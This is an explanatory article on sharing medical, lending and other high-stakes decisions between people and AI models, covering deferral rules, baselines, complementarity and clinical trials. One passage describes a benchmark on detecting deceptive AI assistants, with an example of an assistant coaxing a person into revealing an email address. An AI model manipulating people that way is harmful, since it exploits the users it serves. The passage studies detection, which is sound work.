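# Dividing high-stakes decisions between people and AI models, and measuring what each contributes

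## What it means to share a decision between a person and a model

In medicine, criminal justice, lending and a growing number of other fields, professionals now make some decisions with a model, which may be anything from a simple risk score to a large language model. The model estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer or a borrower is to default, and that estimate plays some part in the decision. The person and the model form a team, and the patient or borrower is affected only by the team's final decision. Whoever sets up the team has to decide who does what, and later has to find out whether the arrangement works. Both tasks are harder than they look, mainly because a team can get good results whether both members contribute or one makes up for the other's mistakes.

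### Four ways to share a decision

Breast screening is a useful example because health services have tried several arrangements on the same task. In the UK's national programme, two trained readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Disagreements go to arbitration, and at some centres every recall does too, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes. The UK has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, which explains much of the interest in having a model do part of the reading.

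The mildest change is to let the model advise. It marks suspicious areas on the image, and the readers can use or ignore the marks but still decide every case. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when more than two answers are possible, the team may settle on one that neither the reader nor the model had proposed.

A clinic can also divide the cases, with a routing rule that sends some scans to the model and the rest to people. Handing a case to the person is called deferral, and the share of cases the model decides without the person is its coverage. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) describes a rule with two thresholds. The model scores each scan from 0 to 1, treats low scores as confidently normal and high scores as confidently suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist.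 In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the model alone cleared the exams it rated low-risk and two radiologists read the others with its support, which cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The Swedish MASAI trial was more cautious and kept a person on every case. According to ecancer, one radiologist read the scans the model rated low-risk and two read those it rated high-risk.

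Under review, the model produces a complete decision and a person approves or stops it. On paper this differs only slightly from advice, but the model's answer now stands unless somebody objects. Utah has been trying this for prescription renewals with a chatbot called Doctronic. In the pilot's opening phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board. Even this phase mixes review with escalation. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, which went to a physician for review, and escalated the other 28% to a physician.

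Finally, the model may decide alone while people audit a sample of its decisions. Utah plans to reach this arrangement in stages. Physicians first check each prescription renewal before it is issued, then shortly afterwards, and then check only a random sample. Fortune (2026) reported that the company intended to sample 10% of renewals. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, though the company expected to automate fully soon.

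The conditions for moving between these stages show how a single figure can be misleading. Doctronic's original agreement allowed the pilot to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so a few common drugs could have supplied most of the evidence for all the others. Each group of medications must now reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

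Agreement rates have a similar weakness. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health, a company with its own renewal pilot, must show more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Agreement that high may mean that the model is nearly always right, or that busy physicians approve whatever appears on the screen, which would leave the model making the decisions in practice. Nobody can tell which from the rate alone. Utah provides some protection against automatic approval in its pilots for new treatments, such as acne creams, by requiring two independent physicians to approve every prescription at the start.

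Most working programmes are hybrids, and their labels can obscure who makes the decision. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* describes an "AI-companion" that replaces one of the two radiologists, with another radiologist settling disagreements. The study says decision-making authority remains with the radiologist, which is true of disputed scans, but when the model and the remaining reader agree, the model's reading has replaced a second human opinion. Such details affect results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reviews trials from Sweden and Denmark and concludes that the gains depend on the tool and on how a programme fits it into the screening pathway.

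### From lists of functions to division by case

In 1951, long before anyone trained a model on mammograms, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements comparing what people and machines do better. This began research on function allocation, the study of how to divide a system's jobs between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011) recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that engineers were still citing the list sixty years later. According to the list, computers were faster and more accurate at deduction, while induction was a job for people. The claim about induction no longer holds up well, because learning a pattern from thousands of past mammograms is a form of induction. Fitts and his co-authors did warn that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

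Later researchers replaced the either-or choice with degrees. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale in 1978. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Further up, it suggests an action, then acts if the person approves, then acts and informs the person afterwards. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a designer can set the level separately for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also pointed out that automation changes what the person does as well as replacing part of it, which matters for every arrangement above. For example, a radiologist who sees only the scans that are difficult for a model has a different job from one who sees them all.

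Advice, review and audit fit naturally on such a scale. Division of cases fits less well, because a programme that clears most scans automatically and refers the rest operates at two levels at once. Fitts assigned whole functions, such as detecting a signal, but a model that scores each scan lets a clinic assign scans individually. This is attractive if the person and the model tend to make errors on different scans. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives some reason to think they do: human readers' errors often come from perception, fatigue or distraction, while models tend to fail when data is unfamiliar or context is missing, so the errors overlap only in part.

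People can also write the routing rule themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 crowd workers look for kinds of online comment on which a toxicity model was trustworthy and write keyword rules to identify them. The model then acted only on comments that matched. This combination beat the model acting on every comment. It also beat purely manual rules when the researchers had trained the model on data from the same community as the comments, but did worse than those rules when they had trained it on other data.

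In radiology, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles, because radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", as Rajpurkar put it in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Under their proposal, the model can prepare the case before the doctor interprets it, the doctor can interpret first and leave the report to the model, or the clinic can allocate cases by complexity. They favoured allocation, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. The editorial did not test the proposal, and they called for pilot programmes to do so.

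### Loss, baselines and complementarity

Comparing these arrangements requires a few terms. The examples in the table use one invented set of 1,000 scans, 10 of which show cancer. A radiologist alone misses 2 of the cancers and recalls 50 healthy women, which makes 52 errors. The model alone makes 43 errors.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A number for how bad a decision turned out to be, averaged over cases | At 1 point per error, the radiologist's loss is 52/1,000 = 0.052 |
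| Accuracy | The share of all cases that the decision-maker gets right | The radiologist is right on 948 of 1,000 scans, or 94.8% |
| Sensitivity | The share of real cancers that the decision-maker catches | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Specificity | The share of healthy cases that the decision-maker clears | 940 of 990, or 94.9% |
| Human-alone baseline | The person's result on these cases without the model | A loss of 0.052 |
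| Model-alone baseline | The model's result on the same cases without the person | A loss of 0.043 |
| Augmentation | The team does better than the person alone | A team loss of 0.045 beats the radiologist, though not the model |
| Complementarity | The team does better than the person alone and the model alone | A team loss of 0.040 beats both |

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when the condition is rare. A program that called all 1,000 scans normal would be 99% accurate, better than the radiologist, but would miss every cancer.

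Complementarity has a compact statement. Write L for average loss on a given set of cases. The team achieves complementarity when

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(model) }

that is, when the team's loss is strictly below the smaller of the two baseline losses. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) traces this condition through several years of formal work, and Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, give the same definition in words. It is a demanding test, and many teams in experiments fail it.

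The condition is either met or not, so it doesn't measure how much the team gained. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which the person has a loss of 0.75, the algorithm 0.5 and the two combined 0.45. The team's loss is 0.30 lower than the person's but only 0.05 lower than the algorithm's. An organisation that could have used the algorithm alone would overstate the value of the pairing sixfold if it quoted the larger figure.

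As models improve, there can also be augmentation without complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who combines their own information with a model's and partly neglects the overlap between the two. If the neglect is mild, the model's help always lowers the person's loss. But once the model's information is precise enough, the model alone does better than the team.

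*Artificial intelligence in breast imaging* summarises a mammography study that scored readers by AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Radiologists scored 0.810 unaided and 0.881 with the model's help, while the model alone scored 0.940. A hospital could truthfully report that AI had made its radiologists much better without mentioning that the model scored higher alone than the radiologists did with its help.

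The two-threshold arrangement did better. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives its results beside both baselines:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average unaided radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model and radiologist, cases divided | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Because the team does better in both columns, it has the lowest loss however one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. This is among the clearest examples of complementarity in the screening literature, but it comes from a retrospective analysis. The test data also included only cancers that screening had detected, so cancers that everyone missed could not count as errors.

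The Spanish trial is harder to classify. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's preset margin. Whether the loss fell depends on how one weighs an extra cancer found against extra women called back. Even if it fell, the trial would establish only augmentation, because it compared the team with ordinary double reading and not with the model reading everything alone.

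### What makes a decision high-stakes

Lai and colleagues developed their keyword rules for content moderation because there are so many comments to review and a mistake about one does limited harm. Decisions in hospitals and courts differ in ways that make it harder to design and evaluate a way of sharing them between a person and a model.

Errors can do serious harm, and the harm differs depending on the direction of the error, which a plain count of errors doesn't show. A missed cancer may shorten a life, whereas a false alarm brings anxiety and further tests. A judge may put other people at risk by releasing a defendant, or may jail someone who would have done nothing wrong.

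Outcomes also arrive late or only in part. To learn whether AI-supported screening missed cancers, the MASAI researchers had to count those that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a clear result (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). In other fields, some outcomes are never known. A court can see whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a detained one would have, and a bank can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. It affects both people and models, because both learn from the outcomes that earlier decisions let them observe.

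Sharing a decision also involves deciding who answers for the result. Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, including those that no physician has read individually. This makes it clear where a complaint goes, but it gives the physician little influence over a particular renewal. The gap between the physician's responsibility and influence widens as the model takes on more.

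In 2022, Lai and colleagues wrote that people in high-stakes fields were expected to make the final decision on every case. That expectation is weakening, but more slowly than news coverage suggests. For example, the Spanish researchers ran ordinary double reading in parallel with the automated strategy, so radiologists still read the scans that the model had cleared.

### The order of the work

For someone who has to set up or assess such an arrangement, the tasks come in a fairly natural order:

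1. Check the potential. If the person and the model fail on the same cases, there is little for a team to gain.
2. Choose the arrangement: advice, division of cases, review, or automation with audits.
3. Set the routing rule, if any cases are to go to one party and not the other.
4. Choose the measure of loss and obtain both baselines, preferably before anyone has seen a result they would like to defend.
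5. Attribute the result, which means working out what the person and the model each contributed to it.
6. Test the team with the people who will do the job, because their behaviour changes once the model is there.
7. Monitor the team in use, since patients, staff and models all change, and decide in advance what will trigger a retreat. In Utah's pilots for new treatments, a severe adverse event suspends the automated pathway and returns every case to physician review.

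## Checking whether the person and the model can improve on each other

Before dividing decisions between a person and a model, it is worth checking whether the pair could do better than either alone. The check requires past cases with known outcomes, and the answers the person and the model each gave without the other. Counting how often both, only the person, only the model, or neither was right gives a joint error table.

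### The joint error table

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a borrower will default:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The person is right in 800 of the 1,000 cases (80%) and the model in 850 (85%). At least one of them is right in 930 cases, so choosing between their answers can score at most 93%, which would require picking the right answer whenever there is one. In the other 70 cases, both answers are wrong.

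*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves this for any measure of loss and uses the ceiling as its test of complementarity, which is much stricter than requiring the team to beat the better party on average. A team that scored 90% in this example would fail the test, although most organisations would be delighted with that result. The ceiling seems more useful as a measure of the room for improvement than as a pass mark.

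The ceiling also applies only when the team chooses between the two parties' answers. If one party values a house at $180,000, the other values it at $230,000 and it sells for $200,000, their average of $205,000 is closer than either estimate. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way, so a team could exceed the ceiling only by rejecting an answer that both parties had given. This may happen occasionally, for instance when a doctor who has to explain a decision notices a mistake in it, but the table can't show how often.

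The ceiling depends on how often the person and the model make errors on the same cases. The next table keeps the person's accuracy at 80% and the model's at 85%, and changes only the number of cases that both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the model right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| 30 | 120 | 170 | 97% |
| 70 | 80 | 130 | 93% |
| 110 | 40 | 90 | 89% |
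| 150 | 0 | 50 | 85% |

If the errors were unrelated, both parties would be wrong in about 3% of cases (20% of 15%), as in the second row. The example pair shares more than twice that many errors, as one would expect if some cases are hard for everybody. In the last row, the person never corrects the model, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy could use the model alone. Somebody who saw only the two accuracy figures couldn't tell these five pairs apart.

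A more accurate model can therefore be less useful to pair with a person. If a new model scores 87%, but the person also makes 110 of its 130 errors, the ceiling on their combined accuracy drops from 93% to 89%.

A team can also have room for improvement and still not improve. The person and the model disagree in 210 cases, and the model is right in 130 of them, or 62%. Whoever chooses between their answers has to be right more often than that to beat the model. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would lower the team's accuracy to 82.5% on average.

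The team has the best chance of outperforming both the person and the model if the 80 cases that only the person gets right are concentrated in kinds of case that somebody can recognise in advance. Suppose that among self-employed applicants only the person is right in 60 cases and only the model in 20. Sending those applicants to the person and everyone else to the model gives 720 + 60 + 110 = 890 correct decisions, or 89%. Donahue and colleagues studied teams whose loss on each kind of case lies between the two parties' own losses. They proved that complementarity is impossible for such a team if each party's loss is the same on every kind of case, or if one party is at least as good as the other on all of them. It is therefore worth building a separate table for each kind of case, where there are enough cases to do so.

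### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that when the person and the model disagree, following whichever is more confident isn't safe, even if both are calibrated. A party is calibrated if, of all the cases it rates at 80%, 80% turn out to be yes, and likewise for every other probability.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. A rule is called reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a minimal requirement, but the only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. Neither averaging the probabilities nor following the more confident party is reliable.

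The method of their proof yields a small example with 34 cases:

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes | Truth | Who is right alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No | Model | 60%, wrong |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No | Person | 60%, wrong |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes | Person | 70%, right |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes | Model | 70%, right |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes | Both | 90%, right |
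| 12 | 100% | 80% | Yes | Both | 90%, right |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the person says 80% in 15 cases, and the answer is yes in 12 of them. Each party alone makes 5 errors. Averaging their probabilities makes 6, and so does following the more confident party. But the two are never wrong on the same case, so the ceiling on their combined accuracy is 100%.

A party's probability is calibrated over all the cases where that party gives it, but it stops being calibrated once we also know the other party's probability. In this example, the answer is always no when the person gives 80% and the model gives 40%. Anyone with records of past cases could learn this and get all 34 right. Calibration describes each party separately, so we can't use it alone to choose between them. We also need to know how the answer depends on both probabilities together.

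Certainty is an exception. When a calibrated party gives a probability of 100%, the answer is always yes, so the other party's opinion cannot change that probability. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors. This requires people or models whose claims of certainty are never wrong, a condition that is hard to meet in practice.

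The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy, and it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. When probabilities are scored by squared error, averaging them is always at least as good as using the worse party's alone. The positive results that Peng and colleagues review require either independent errors, which can't be assumed for a person and a model, or data on how the parties behave jointly.

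In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. They compared the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025, with the majority answer of several people, drawn from about 420 online participants. They dropped one source on which the model scored 98%. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate both parties' confidence and set the rules for choosing between them, then tested the rules on the other 952.

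People scored 49.9% on the test questions and the model scored 68.9%. The best confidence-based rules scored 69.3%, but the study had only a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the result can't be distinguished from no gain. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. The rules achieved roughly a twentieth of the possible gain over the model.

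This is partly because the model's confidence was often similar whether it was right or wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which of its answers to overrule. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix that.

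The kind of question may be a better guide. In one set of deception questions, people scored 83% and the model 82%, but their errors were almost entirely different. People noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing someone into revealing an email address, while the model detected technical threats such as suspicious links. A rule based on this distinction looks promising but would need testing on new questions, because Xu and colleagues found the pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards.

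They also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. Showing participants the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by only 5 where it was wrong, and the 5-point rise could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from people adopting answers the model already had right.

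In another version, the model broke each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts. But the method failed on every deception question, because the parts covered the topic of the conversation and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

The 0.4-point gain came from lay participants working with one small model, so it is weak evidence of what specialists could add. The gap between the ceiling and the result is more useful, because specialists working with a model would also need a way to tell whose answer to follow in each case.

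### When nobody knows how good the model is

An organisation can often compare a model's predictions with its staff's long before it learns which were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study how a person can safely use a model in the meantime. They assume that the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how these relate to the model's, but not how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. They then look for a way of using the model that beats ignoring it at every level of model quality the person considers plausible. Because the comparison is only with the person working alone, this is strictly a test of augmentation, not complementarity.

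A person can use a model's forecasts to improve their own if the model's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and the person's and model's errors are not positively correlated. To do this, the person takes the part of the model's forecast that their own forecast doesn't predict and shifts their answer a little in that direction. With squared error as the loss, this adjustment helps at every plausible level of quality.

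If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe adjustment of this kind exists only when

γ < δ × (variance of the person's errors ÷ variance of the person's forecasts)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and error makes up 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts, γ must stay below 0.20. For a better forecaster, with 10% error, it must stay below 0.05. So the better the forecaster, the smaller γ must be for them to use a model of unknown quality safely. Byun and Wilder describe the region where the model still helps as closer to automation, because the reason for using the model there is the person's weakness as a forecaster.

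They then measured the correlation for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two collections of forecasts. ForecastBench has 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and time series, and the other collection covers the results of 43 social science survey experiments. With ordinary prompts, errors were positively correlated, at 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments. The 0.96 may partly reflect the events themselves, because if two forecasters both say 50% and the event happens, both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, however differently they reasoned.

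Prompting helped only a little. The researchers asked the models to correct for likely human errors, to argue against the obvious answer, or to rely on different information. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only arguing against the obvious answer on the survey experiments produced a negative correlation. In that case, the combined forecast had a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the human forecasts after the best rescaling. Later models may behave differently, but a model's errors aren't necessarily independent of human errors.

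None of this applies when the person knows exactly how both sets of forecasts jointly relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder also show that such a person can benefit from any model that isn't completely redundant. This result and the no-free-lunch theorem are both strong reasons to collect outcomes on a sample of cases before relying on a model.

### Measuring what one party knows beyond the other

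The joint error table counts right and wrong answers, but it doesn't show how far anyone could reduce the remaining errors using the available information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*.

They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every available signal relates to the outcome and always makes the best decision. A signal can be a case feature, a model's prediction or a person's decision. Write R(V) for the average payoff this decision-maker gets from seeing signal V, where a higher payoff means a lower loss. The information value of V is

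R(V) − R(nothing)

where R(nothing) is the payoff from making the best single decision for every case. To find what V adds to a party's decisions D, they compare the ideal decision-maker who sees both with one who sees only D:

R(D and V) − R(D)

Any information a person used should show up in their decisions. If adding V to those decisions barely improves predictions of the outcome, either V contains little information about the outcome or the person had already used it. Using the model's predictions as V and the person's decisions as D gives the model's information value beyond the person. Swapping them gives the person's information value beyond the model.

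The estimate needs, for each past case, the party's independent decision, the signal and the true outcome:

1. Train a statistical model to predict the outcome from the party's decisions alone.
2. Train another to predict it from the decisions and the signal together.
3. For every case, turn each predicted probability into the decision with the highest expected payoff.
4. Score both decisions against the true outcome, and average the difference.

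The statistical models should be tested on cases they weren't trained on, since otherwise chance patterns look like information. They also need to be well calibrated, because the ideal decision-maker treats their probabilities as correct.

We can apply the method to the 1,000 cases above, assuming that yes and no are equally common and that errors are split evenly between them. The ideal decision-maker scores 80% using only the person's answers and 85% after adding the model's, a gain of 5 points. Adding the person's yes-or-no answers to the model's gains nothing, even though the ceiling is 8 points higher. When the two disagree, the model is more likely to be right, so the best policy is to follow the model every time.

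Knowing whether the person agrees with the model still helps to show how far to trust a decision, because the model is right in 91% of the cases where the person agrees and in 62% of the others. To raise accuracy, the decision-maker needs a signal of when the person is right in a disagreement. In the example with self-employed applicants, employment status provides that signal, and using it raises accuracy by 4 percentage points.

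Guo and colleagues tested whether their measure identifies which model helps real people more. They asked 421 online participants to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, and then to revise each estimate after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the features, including the rating of the house's materials, so that participants couldn't interpret them. One model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that participants could interpret. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But an ideal user could have cut the error in human estimates by 4.6 percentage points with the first model, compared with 2.0 with the second.

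| Average reduction in participants' error, in percentage points | Model with more to add | Model with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction with a standard explanation | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction with complementary information highlighted | 6.94 | 5.31 |

These reductions can exceed the ideal figures because they start from people's raw estimates, while the ideal user has already corrected any systematic errors in them.

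Overall, the model with more to add reduced error slightly more (6.24 points against 5.96), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It did slightly worse when participants saw only its prediction, and was clearly ahead only when the display highlighted the features that gave it information people lacked. The experiment therefore supports a narrow claim, that people do better with a more complementary model when the display points out the extra information it has. The test was also favourable, because the researchers had created the information gap themselves.

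Their analysis of deepfake detection suggests how much can go missing. In an earlier experiment, 5,524 people had judged whether videos were fake, seen a model's prediction and then given a final judgement. Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the total available information value each set of judgements carried:

| Judgements | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| Model's predictions | About 65% |
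| People's first judgements | About 15% |
| Final judgements, after seeing the model's prediction | About 30% |

The shares overlap, so they needn't add up to 100%. Seeing the model's prediction doubled the information in people's judgements, but their final judgements still contained less than half of the information in the prediction. As with the mammography readers, looking only at the improvement would make this seem like a success. People may also count evidence twice when the model's prediction is based on things they have already noticed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses this double counting.

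People and the model did seem to notice different things. People underused a flickering face as a clue, and the model relied less than people did on whether someone in the video had dark skin.

The results were more encouraging for chest X-rays. The researchers compared how well radiologists' reports and five image models predicted heart problems, defined by blood tests. Each model captured at least 20% of the available information value that the reports had missed, and the reports added information to every model. This shows that radiologists and models could each improve on the other, though nobody in that analysis worked with a model.

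### What the data must contain

All these checks need independent answers from the person and the model, so the person should commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and records from a clinic that already uses the model are unsuitable. Even careful studies can fall short of this. Xu and colleagues let participants in their unassisted condition use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Some of the "human" answers may therefore contain a model's mistakes, which would make human and model errors overlap more than if the participants had worked without AI.

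A coarse record can also omit some of what people know. A doctor who writes only "yes" may have been nearly certain or almost undecided, and the information-value estimate will treat these cases alike. Recording a probability takes little effort and makes the estimate more informative.

The checks also need a trusted ground truth. Blood tests gave the X-ray analysis an outcome that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. If a panel of radiologists had supplied the ground truth instead, any mistake the panel shared with the radiologist would have counted as correct, and a model that avoided it would have been marked wrong. Selective labels cause a different problem, because a bank could fill in the lending table above only for loans it had made.

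The most important cell is often small. The 80 cases that only the person gets right are 8% of the total, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.5% to 10%. With 100 cases instead of 1,000, that range would widen to about 4% to 15%, and dividing the cases by type makes each estimate less precise still. The case-by-case records are worth keeping because they later help to separate what each party contributed. The counts apply only to the model version tested, because a replacement with the same accuracy may fail on different cases.

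## Choosing between advice, division of cases and automation

A joint error table shows how much a person and a model could gain from each other, but the actual gain depends on how the work is arranged. Most organisations start with advice because it is the least disruptive option. Researchers have also tested advice far more often than the alternatives, and their results depend heavily on whether the person or the model was initially better at the task.

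### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the model alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

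| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better party, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better party, where the model was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The average team achieved augmentation but not complementarity. As the last two rows show, teams usually did better than either the person or the model alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but usually did worse than the model alone when the model was stronger.

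One set of experiments in the review shows this neatly, because the interface, the pool of participants and the model's accuracy were the same for both tasks:

| Task | Model alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. That is plausible, but part of the reversal has a simpler cause: the team has to beat whichever of the two is better alone. Advice usually helps people, which is enough when the person is the better one. When the model is better, the person has to improve enough to overtake it. Advice actually helped people more where the model was better (g = 0.74, against 0.46 where the person was better). The participants gained 14 points on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds,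 but on hotel reviews they started behind the model.

Advice is a sensible starting point if an organisation's staff outperform the model. If the model outperforms the staff, its advice will probably make their decisions more accurate, but still less accurate than the model's own.

The review contains much less evidence about other arrangements. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. Only 3 experiments assigned the person and the model separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these combinations outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or crowd workers, so the averages are a reasonable guide to what tends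 to happen with advice but do not reliably predict results at a particular hospital or bank.

### Doctors working with language models

The review covers research up to June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Later medical trials have tested advice from large language models. Three of them report results for doctors alone, doctors with the model and the model alone. All three used vignettes (written descriptions of cases).

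*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors worked with or without OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and others answered first.

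The last column below shows how much of the gap between their own score and the model's doctors closed with the model's help. At 100% they would match the model, and above 100% they would outperform it, which would be complementarity.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |
| Nephrology | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 51% |
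| United States, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | about 83% |
| United States, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | about 58% |

In every row the doctors improved substantially and the model alone still scored highest. The American result is less clear, because the difference between the assisted doctors and the model wasn't statistically significant. However, the model's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The trial's abstract gives the model's score as 90%, which appears to be a median, whereas the doctors' scores are means. The model's mean was 87%.

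In the nephrology trial, doctors with access to GPT-5 failed to use good advice far more often than they were misled by bad advice. They answered first, then saw the model's suggestion and could revise. In the 178 cases where the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctors corrected 85 of their answers. Only 1 of their 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

The doctors' first answers, given before they saw the model's advice, were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no model to consult. The gap may be due to chance, but people may also try less hard when they know help is coming. That possibility is a reason to prefer a separate unassisted group as the human-alone baseline. The American trial used first answers as its baseline, so it may have overstated the model's benefit.

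An earlier trial with the same vignettes found no significant benefit from giving doctors ordinary access to GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the way their system structured the collaboration. They may be right, but experience with generative AI could also explain some of the difference, because 32% of the earlier participants had never used it, compared with 8% of those in the later trial.

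The trial found no significant overall difference between doctors who saw the model's opinion first and those who saw it second, but it was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The doctor's answers also influenced the model, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before the model sees the doctor's.

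Doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases in the Pakistani trial, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the trial's lead researcher works. These cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to miss. They would suit division of cases if a clinic could recognise them beforehand, but the trial identified them only afterwards.

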